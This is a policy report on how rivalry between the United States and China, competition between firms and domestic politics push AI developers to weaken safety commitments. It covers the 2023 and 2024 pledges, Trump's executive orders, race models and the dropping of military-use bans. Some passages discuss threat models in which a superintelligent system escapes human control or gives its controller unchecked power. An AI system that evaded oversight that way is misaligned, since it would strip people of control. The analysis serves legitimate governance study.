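# How rivalry between states presses AI developers to loosen their safety commitments

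## What AI developers have promised, and to whom

An AI safety commitment is a developer's public or contractual promise to limit how it builds, releases or lets others use its AI models. The promises that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese ones include Zhipu and DeepSeek. Since 2018, frontier developers have made many such promises and have weakened or withdrawn some.

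One explanation for the retreat is an AI arms race, in which states seek military or strategic advantage from AI and each speeds up in response to the other. On this view, neither the United States nor China thinks it can risk having cautious developers, so developers loosen their promises in the name of national security. Alternatively, a company may loosen a promise because another company is about to overtake it, or because its own government dislikes the promise for reasons that have little to do with any foreign power.

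### Four kinds of promise

A use restriction is a rule, in a usage policy or a contract, on what customers may do with a model. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. A red line is a use that a developer will not permit whatever the customer offers. Use restrictions bind the customer but don't change the model, so Claude might be quite capable of the forbidden work.

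Developers train models to refuse certain requests from anyone, such as a request for instructions on making a nerve agent. Because these trained refusals are part of the model, a developer can change them without changing any published text. A developer that wants to please one customer can train a version that refuses less.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI published one, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Some frameworks include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or withhold a model if the safeguards are not in place. Sixteen companies accepted a general version of that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme",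 not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Developers also promise to test their models and disclose what they find. At Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British government's testing institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

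The American commitments of 2023 require red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the commitments do not explicitly link the results to the decision to deploy. A company could find a danger in testing, publish the finding, release the model anyway and still keep to the letter of its promise.

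### Who can hold a developer to its word

For trained refusals the answer is simple: nobody outside the company, unless a contract or a law happens to require them.

Use restrictions are more complicated because it is mostly the developer that enforces them, against its customers, and it can cut off a customer that breaks one. If a restriction is part of a contract, a court can hold both parties to it. But the restriction inconveniences the customer, who has no reason to sue to keep it. The people protected by a ban on surveillance, for example, are not parties to the contract, so the developer and customer can agree to remove the ban without their consent.

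A large customer can refuse to buy unless a developer drops its limits on use. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the developer. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors that this language could conflict with ordinary commercial guardrails and acceptable-use policies, and suggested that some might have to consider a split product strategy.

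AI companies first adopted safety frameworks and made promises to test voluntarily, and legislators have since turned parts of these commitments into law. By October 2026, several US states required transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois required safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The trade publication CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's governance framework now describes its protocols in the terms of California's AI act. Where such a law applies, a regulator can enforce only the commitments that the legislature wrote into it.

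General consumer law offers another way to hold developers to their promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its chairman has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies on that basis, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). An investigation does not establish that a company broke the law. Deception law also best suits cases where a company breaks a promise it still displays, but in most of the disputed cases the company announces that the promise has changed.

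Because these promises are voluntary, the company that wrote one can rewrite it. The signatories at Seoul said openly that their approaches "may evolve" and that they will publish any changes and their reasons. This reservation also covers the paragraph about not deploying dangerous models at all. A developer that softens its framework and explains why has therefore arguably done what it agreed to do. The duty to give reasons does help anyone trying to work out why a promise changed, if the stated reason is the real one.

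### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented them as a step towards an executive order and legislation. The eight promises included internal and external testing, protection of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), labelling of AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what new models can and cannot do. None of the eight was a promise to pause or to rule out military use.

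The text had gaps that a reader of the announcement could easily miss. The promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the full text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). Read literally, this wording did not require a company to red-team a new model that only matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The companies also said that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulation covers the same issues, which does not oblige them to keep the commitments that long. An Associated Press report, published by PBS News as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

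Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September version changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so that it also covered new models from companies behind the frontier.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

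A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to advertise how it guards its weights. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior. Promises with no monitoring and no penalties were already producing uneven results before Donald Trump returned to office. The evidence ends three weeks before his return, so his administration's AI policy did not cause those results.

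The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 were more ambitious, since they required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They were also more international. The British and South Korean governments announced them, and the first sixteen signatories included Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). At that point, rivalry between the United States and China did not stop developers from both countries from signing the same text.

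### Executive Order 14179 and the aim of "dominance"

Biden's promised executive order, number 14110, followed in October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's copy of the US Code. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that aim.

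This order changed the government's attitude to the companies' safety commitments but did not cancel them. The review covered actions by government agencies, not the promises companies had made in July 2023, before Biden's order. Wang and colleagues note that rescinding Biden's order did not undo those promises. But Biden's White House had presented voluntary promises as the first stage of binding law, and a company that weakened one after January 2025 had less reason to expect that law to follow. The text does not establish that the arms race drove this change. It names no rival country, and although "dominance" implies rivals, the opening section also contains complaints about "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas", which are domestic disputes.

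The US government has continued to seek voluntary commitments from AI developers. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their growing capacity for cyberattack, according to Crowell & Moring. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Baker Botts quotes Trump's description of it as "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed on deadlines of the end of the year for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The same administration that made dominance its aim therefore also asked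 developers for new promises, which is hard to explain if safeguards simply fall away as rivalry grows.

### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States had each set up a government institute to test frontier models. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". Under the same announcement, the institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its concerns and gained a team on criminal misuse.

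The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. A notice by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as the "core mission under a new name". The duties listed in the Commerce Department's statement seem to support Carvao on the centre's purpose and MacKenzie on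 its daily work. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so developers that had promised to share their models for testing can still do so. But it must also assess the systems of "adversary" countries, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure US dominance of international standards.

### Three contests

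People who speak of "the AI race" often mean several contests at once. Axios paraphrased Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as warning about "race conditions", or pressure to outpace "rivals or rival nations". The distinction between competing with other companies and competing with other countries is central to this report.

States, above all the United States and China, compete for military and economic power. Firms compete for customers, investment and the best model. Governments also contend with firms in their own country over who decides what a model may do. All three rivalries were visible within about a week in early 2026. Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and tied delay to having "a significant lead". After Anthropic refused the Defense Department over weapons and surveillance, the department stopped using Claude and labelled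 the company a supply chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of defence work. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

China is in the background, but a government can want control over its suppliers without a foreign enemy, and OpenAI would have wanted the contract anyway. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies themselves were to blame. He argued that by stalling regulation for years, they had kept their promises from becoming rules that would also have bound their competitors. His explanation is about domestic politics and doesn't depend on China either. Commercial rivalry also doesn't always push companies towards fewer safeguards. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after its refusal, although a few days of downloads are weak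 evidence of what customers will reward over years.

The contests also feed one another. An official can cite China to win an argument with an American supplier, and a company can cite China to avoid a rule that would cost it money. This is why the stated reason for a change is evidence about its cause and no more than that. For any weakened promise there are four things to find out:

1. What exactly did the developer promise, and in which of the four forms?
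2. Who wanted it changed: the developer, a customer, an investor or a government?
3. What reason did they give?
4. Which explains the change best: rivalry between states, rivalry between firms or domestic politics?

It is hard to tell whether rivalry between states caused a developer to change a commitment, but the timing helps. A change that follows a Chinese advance and was requested by defence officials suggests rivalry between states. One that follows a competitor's product launch suggests market pressure, even if the developer cites national security. One that follows a change of administration may have more to do with the election. When several of these happen together, a useful test is whether the developer would have made the same change without a foreign rival.

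## The argument that rivalry between states lowers safeguards

Knowing how a foreign rival could lead a developer to change a promise helps us judge whether the developer would have changed it anyway. The usual argument starts from the premise that advanced AI will give military and economic power to the state that has it first. A second premise is that safeguards take time, require money or reduce capability, and that a rival state might refuse to accept these drawbacks. A state that fears falling behind will therefore want its own developers to use fewer safeguards, and it has several ways to get them to do so.

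*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. According to the paper, a race would leave less time to make such systems controllable, draw money and researchers away from safety work, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on research that both need. The paper also warns that "market competition or an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints". Market competition and an arms race are different causes, and much of the formal work on races also leaves unclear which one it describes, because the players in its models could be states or companies.

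### A table in which both sides cut safety

Suppose states A and B are each developing a powerful AI system, and each can either take care or cut safety to go faster. The numbers below are invented and rank the outcomes for each state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

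If state B takes care, state A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A gets 1 by taking care and 2 by cutting safety. A does better by cutting safety in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore cut safety and get 2 each, although both would prefer that they each took care and got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both cut safety is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone. This can happen even if neither state is reckless or wrong about the danger.

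A promise to take care doesn't change the result. If A makes one, B's best reply is still to cut safety, and A gets 1 point for keeping its word. A fine worth 2 points on whichever side cuts safety would make taking care the better choice whatever the other side did. A government can fine the companies under its jurisdiction, but no government can fine both the United States and China.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general rule for games like this one. All three worked at OpenAI, and their players are companies. Let *a* be a player's payoff when both take care, *b* its payoff when it alone takes care, *c* when it alone cuts safety and *d* when both cut. If the player thinks that the other will take care with probability *p*, it should take care when

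*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the table's numbers, the left side is 1 + 2*p* and the right side is 2 + 2*p*. Cutting safety is one point better for A however much it trusts B, so more trust won't change A's best choice unless the payoffs also change.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree, as it is in practice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level.

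A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage in capability Δ (delta). Armstrong and colleagues state the leader's safety level with only a brief explanation, but it follows from a choice that the laggard has to make:

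- The laggard can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- The laggard can undercut the leader. To make up the gap in capability, it has to set its own safety lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. It then wins, and its system works with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also what the option is worth.

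The laggard has no reason to undercut as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the fraction is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, safety is complete.

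In the middle case, the leader can't simply decide to be safer. Suppose it tries a safety level of 0.8. The laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which would be worth just under 0.6 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. So the laggard undercuts, the leader lowers its safety to get back in front, and the laggard lowers its own again. They stop when the leader reaches 0.5, because undercutting and giving way are then both worth 0.3 to the laggard.

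A safety commitment in this model would be a pledge to keep *s* at some fixed level. The leader can keep the pledge without losing only while its lead, divided by the enmity, is at least that high. If a leader pledges 0.5 and its lead then shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the highest level it can keep without losing falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so it must break the pledge or lose. If the model is reasonably accurate, we would expect developers to weaken their promises when a rival catches up or hostility grows, and to prefer conditional commitments, such as Anthropic's promise of delay that depends on "a significant lead".

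Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less about each other. The table below gives the results of their formulas for an enmity of 1, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
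| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands is more cautious because it can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close competitor can see that it has to cut safety. The order of the last two rows can reverse, however. When enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

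Adding teams increases the danger in the first and third rows, unless the teams are so far apart in skill that none of them takes risks. In the second row, adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The model would work just as well if every team were an American company, so we can't use it to determine whether commercial rivalry or rivalry between states weakened a promise. The two rivalries probably differ in *e*. A company that loses a product race loses customers and perhaps its independence, but a state that loses a race for a decisive weapon may expect to lose its security, and it will accept much more risk to avoid that.

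### What later models change

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score wins every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write *k* for a state's capability minus its safety, and the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* approaches infinity, luck no longer affects the outcome, and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by the enmity.

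When luck decides most of a race's outcome, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances of winning, so states remain careful. Races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the American and British governments thought they could forecast the remaining work, and spending to speed it up rose sharply.

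Allowing for luck also changes the finding about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is then more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive; in one simulated example, the switch occurs at an *m* of about 6. In less decisive races, states with public knowledge often learn that they are far apart in capability and have little reason to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that hype about fast and certain progress can add to the danger by making a race look more decisive than it is.

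They also consider races between different kinds of government, assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. On that assumption, a democracy chooses less safety when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. American officials and executives make a similar argument about China.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over several rounds, in each of which a state can deploy the technology at once or wait until it understands it better. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough, a gap between the two states can be riskier than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance of winning honestly, and runners who are hopelessly far behind give up, but a runner who is some way behind may be able to win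 only by taking a short cut. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a bigger lead could only make the outcome safer.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one worked case, with an enmity of 0.3, both sides avoid the most powerful version as long as each use by a state that hasn't mastered it carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If research lowers that chance below about 17 per cent, both sides use it at every stage of the race, and the additional uses raise the total risk even though each one is safer. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, and it matters less when enmity is high, because hostile states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

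*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the claim that laggards lower their safeguards. People played a simplified race in which they chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and differences in appetite for risk didn't fully explain the results. A game among volunteers is weak evidence about how defence ministries and company boards behave, but it suggests that competition can lower safety even among people who understand the risk.

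Stafford and Trager describe a possible remedy from the same research in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body for civil nuclear power. They propose a pact in which the laggard stays out of one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical knowledge in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep to such a pact out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer.

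### How pressure on a state reaches a company

In all these models, the player that is racing also decides how safe to be. In the United States, however, the government competes with China, while companies write most of the safety commitments. The government's fears could change a company's promises through four main channels.

A government can make looser restrictions a condition of sale, as the Pentagon did when it ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. This raises the reward for loosening a promise, but only affects companies that want the contract. If one supplier accepts the terms, a supplier that refuses loses the sale, and the military still gets a model for the disputed use. In that situation, much of the pressure comes from commercial rivalry, even if the demand began with fear of a foreign state.

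A government can also threaten a developer that refuses its demands. A supply chain risk designation, for example, costs a company more than the contract in dispute. But a government may make such a threat simply because it wants control over its suppliers, so the threat is good evidence of pressure from state rivalry only if the demand would plausibly help the government against a foreign rival.

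Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability law and customers, which have made safety failures expensive for the company that causes them. Together these pressures set a minimum standard that no competitor can go below. If a government removes that standard, or stops building one, safety depends entirely on voluntary promises.

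*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the case for removing minimum safeguards the "Regulation Sacrifice" argument. Its supporters claim that regulation slows a country down and that a technological lead will last. From this they argue that racing ahead without safety measures makes the country more secure. The argument rests on an older theory, which the paper traces to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, that a clearly stronger side keeps the peace because it has no need to fight and its opponents would be foolish to try. The paper treats the security claim as an assumption that needs proof.

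Deregulation should affect all American developers at about the same time, while a threat targets one company and purchase terms apply to companies that sell to the government. So when only one developer weakens a safety commitment, deregulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A company may loosen a safety promise even if no official asks it to, because its leaders think a rival state will otherwise win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". In the 2013 model, such a belief raises enmity, *e*. An executive who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1, and with a lead of 0.2 would accept a safety level of only 0.2.

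OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AI of human generality first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That amounts to an enmity near 0 towards a certain kind of rival. The promise would do little about a race with China if OpenAI's leaders didn't think a Chinese project could qualify.

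Belief is the hardest of the four channels to test because it leaves no contract or order as evidence, and because a statement about China can be both sincere and useful to a company.

### Is the race a story that suits those who tell it?

Some critics think the argument starts from a false or self-serving premise. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as if there were one. They thought the talk alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that left room for cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He disputed the claim that the United States and China were already racing to superintelligence, and warned that Americans could make it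 true by acting on it.

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power have long worked to agreed limits on acceptable risk, and they have to show that a system stays within them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to replace those limits with vaguer and looser standards. According to the paper, the military then gets less reliable systems, which harms the national security that supporters of the looser standards invoke.

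A reader can accept either criticism without the other. The conduct of Chinese developers is evidence of whether the race is real, but it is weak evidence of the motives of the Americans who talk about it. A company can also profit from saying there is a race when there is one.

Belief in a race can change what governments and companies do, even if the race isn't real. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a Cold War example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The American total passed 1,000 by 1965.

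The atomic bomb is a similar case, and it shows that fear of a rival can start a programme that continues after the threat has faded. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

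These examples suggest that fear of China could have affected an American developer's promises even if China turned out to be far behind. To support their case about motives, critics need evidence that the people who cited the race wanted the change for other reasons and would have made it anyway.

### Does a lead buy safety?

Defenders of racing accept most of the argument so far, but reply that if close competition makes developers careless, the solution is to build a lead large enough to leave room for caution.

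Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to "give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman), and he wants the United States and its allies to develop it first. He argues that a healthy lead would give them time to make the technology safe, while a country with a rival close behind would have no time to spare. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), argues for limiting China's access to advanced chips, which he thinks could keep the United States and its allies ahead. On this view, a democratic lead is a safeguard because it prevents an authoritarian state from dominating the world and leaves time for safety work.

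The 2013 model supports part of this. With an enmity of 0.4, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1. But that calculation holds enmity fixed, and an open attempt to get permanently ahead is likely to raise it. If enmity rises from 0.4 to 1 while the lead doubles, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In general, a larger lead raises safety only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion. Export controls may widen the lead by slowing the rival down, but they may also raise enmity by persuading the rival that the other side means to dominate it.

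Katzke and Futerman argue that racing defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept its supporters' assumptions that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They then consider what a rival would do.

If China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which they think is unlikely given the data centres and energy it would need. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win the race itself, but then the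 race would be very close, and the United States wouldn't have the lead that was supposed to give it time to be cautious.

A rival state can catch up cheaply if its spies can steal a model's weights, but it has more reason to use force if they can't.

They see two further dangers even without a war. The first is that a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, since a rival could match gradual progress, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to develop methods of control. The second is that whoever controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a project to defend democracy could end it at home.

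A state could still decide to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead and accept the 10 per cent risk. This calculation assumes that the United States can't affect what China does. If an agreement could bring the 20 per cent risk below 10 per cent, the same leaders would do better to hold back.

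For this reason Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model and propose a trust dilemma instead. In their example each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then under the rule from Askell and colleagues holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*. The state should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine, whereas in the earlier table it should race whatever the value of *p*.

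The dispute therefore depends heavily on how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman give a lone winner a payoff of only 2 because they expect it to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks the winner could avoid all three would put the payoff above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

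*The Manhattan Trap* is about a national project to build superintelligence, which it distinguishes from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage over China. The paper's reply is therefore strongest when a developer cites the race to justify weakening a pause commitment on its most advanced models. It is weaker when a government wants an existing model for surveillance or weapons, because an official can want that without expecting a decisive military advantage and without much fear of losing control of the model.

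In a trust dilemma, a conditional commitment can be enough to produce cooperation. If one side credibly promises to hold back as long as the other does, the other gains by doing the same. But it is hard to make such a promise credible. Katzke and Futerman describe a public statement as a relatively weak way to commit, because a state that breaks its word mainly damages its reputation. They put more weight on verification, which lets each state check that the other is holding back. A developer's published safety commitment is usually just a public statement, and it doesn't let the developer check what a rival state is doing.

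## Google, OpenAI and Meta drop their bans on military use, 2018–2025

Google, OpenAI and Meta each published a rule against some or all military work, and each had loosened it by February 2025.

| Developer and date of change | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harm to oneself or others, for example to "develop or use weapons" |
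| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No listed exclusions; work should respect international law and human rights, and its benefits should outweigh its risks |

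### Project Maven and Google's principles of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used Google's image-recognition software to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against it. According to AI Business (2018), the signatories objected to a "biased and weaponized" use of AI and warned that the project would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent". *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens of employees resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, AP reported the company's new AI principles.

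The warning about talent was a commercial argument for restraint. A company that engineers refuse to work for can fall behind its competitors, so rivalry between firms gave Google a reason to adopt a ban in 2018.

In the principles, Google listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance, but only if it violated international norms. The other two kinds were more general and covered technology likely to cause overall harm and technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

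Google never promised to stay out of military work altogether. In the same document, it said it would continue to work with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. The weapons ban might not even have excluded Maven, since software that sorts video has many uses besides helping to injure people. Google also named no outside body to decide such questions.

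According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, the data-analysis company Palantir took over Maven after Google left. The Pentagon therefore still had a supplier, but Google's refusal may have had more influence on other developers. Many of them, including Meta and Anthropic, later forbade military use of their own models.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI's ban was broader than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and named "military and warfare" as an example alongside weapons development. OpenAI then rewrote the policy and removed "military and warfare" without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported it two days later.

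Read literally, OpenAI's old policy barred an army from using ChatGPT even to process purchase orders. The new policy allows this because it bans particular acts rather than all military use. Niko Felix, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI's technology may not be used by anyone, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the change to OpenAI's policy left room for the company to support military operations as long as it did not work on weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command and control systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to legality. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a rule requiring customers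 to obey the law prohibits much less than the old ban did.

Felix said that OpenAI wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply, and that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told Army Technology that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed this work.

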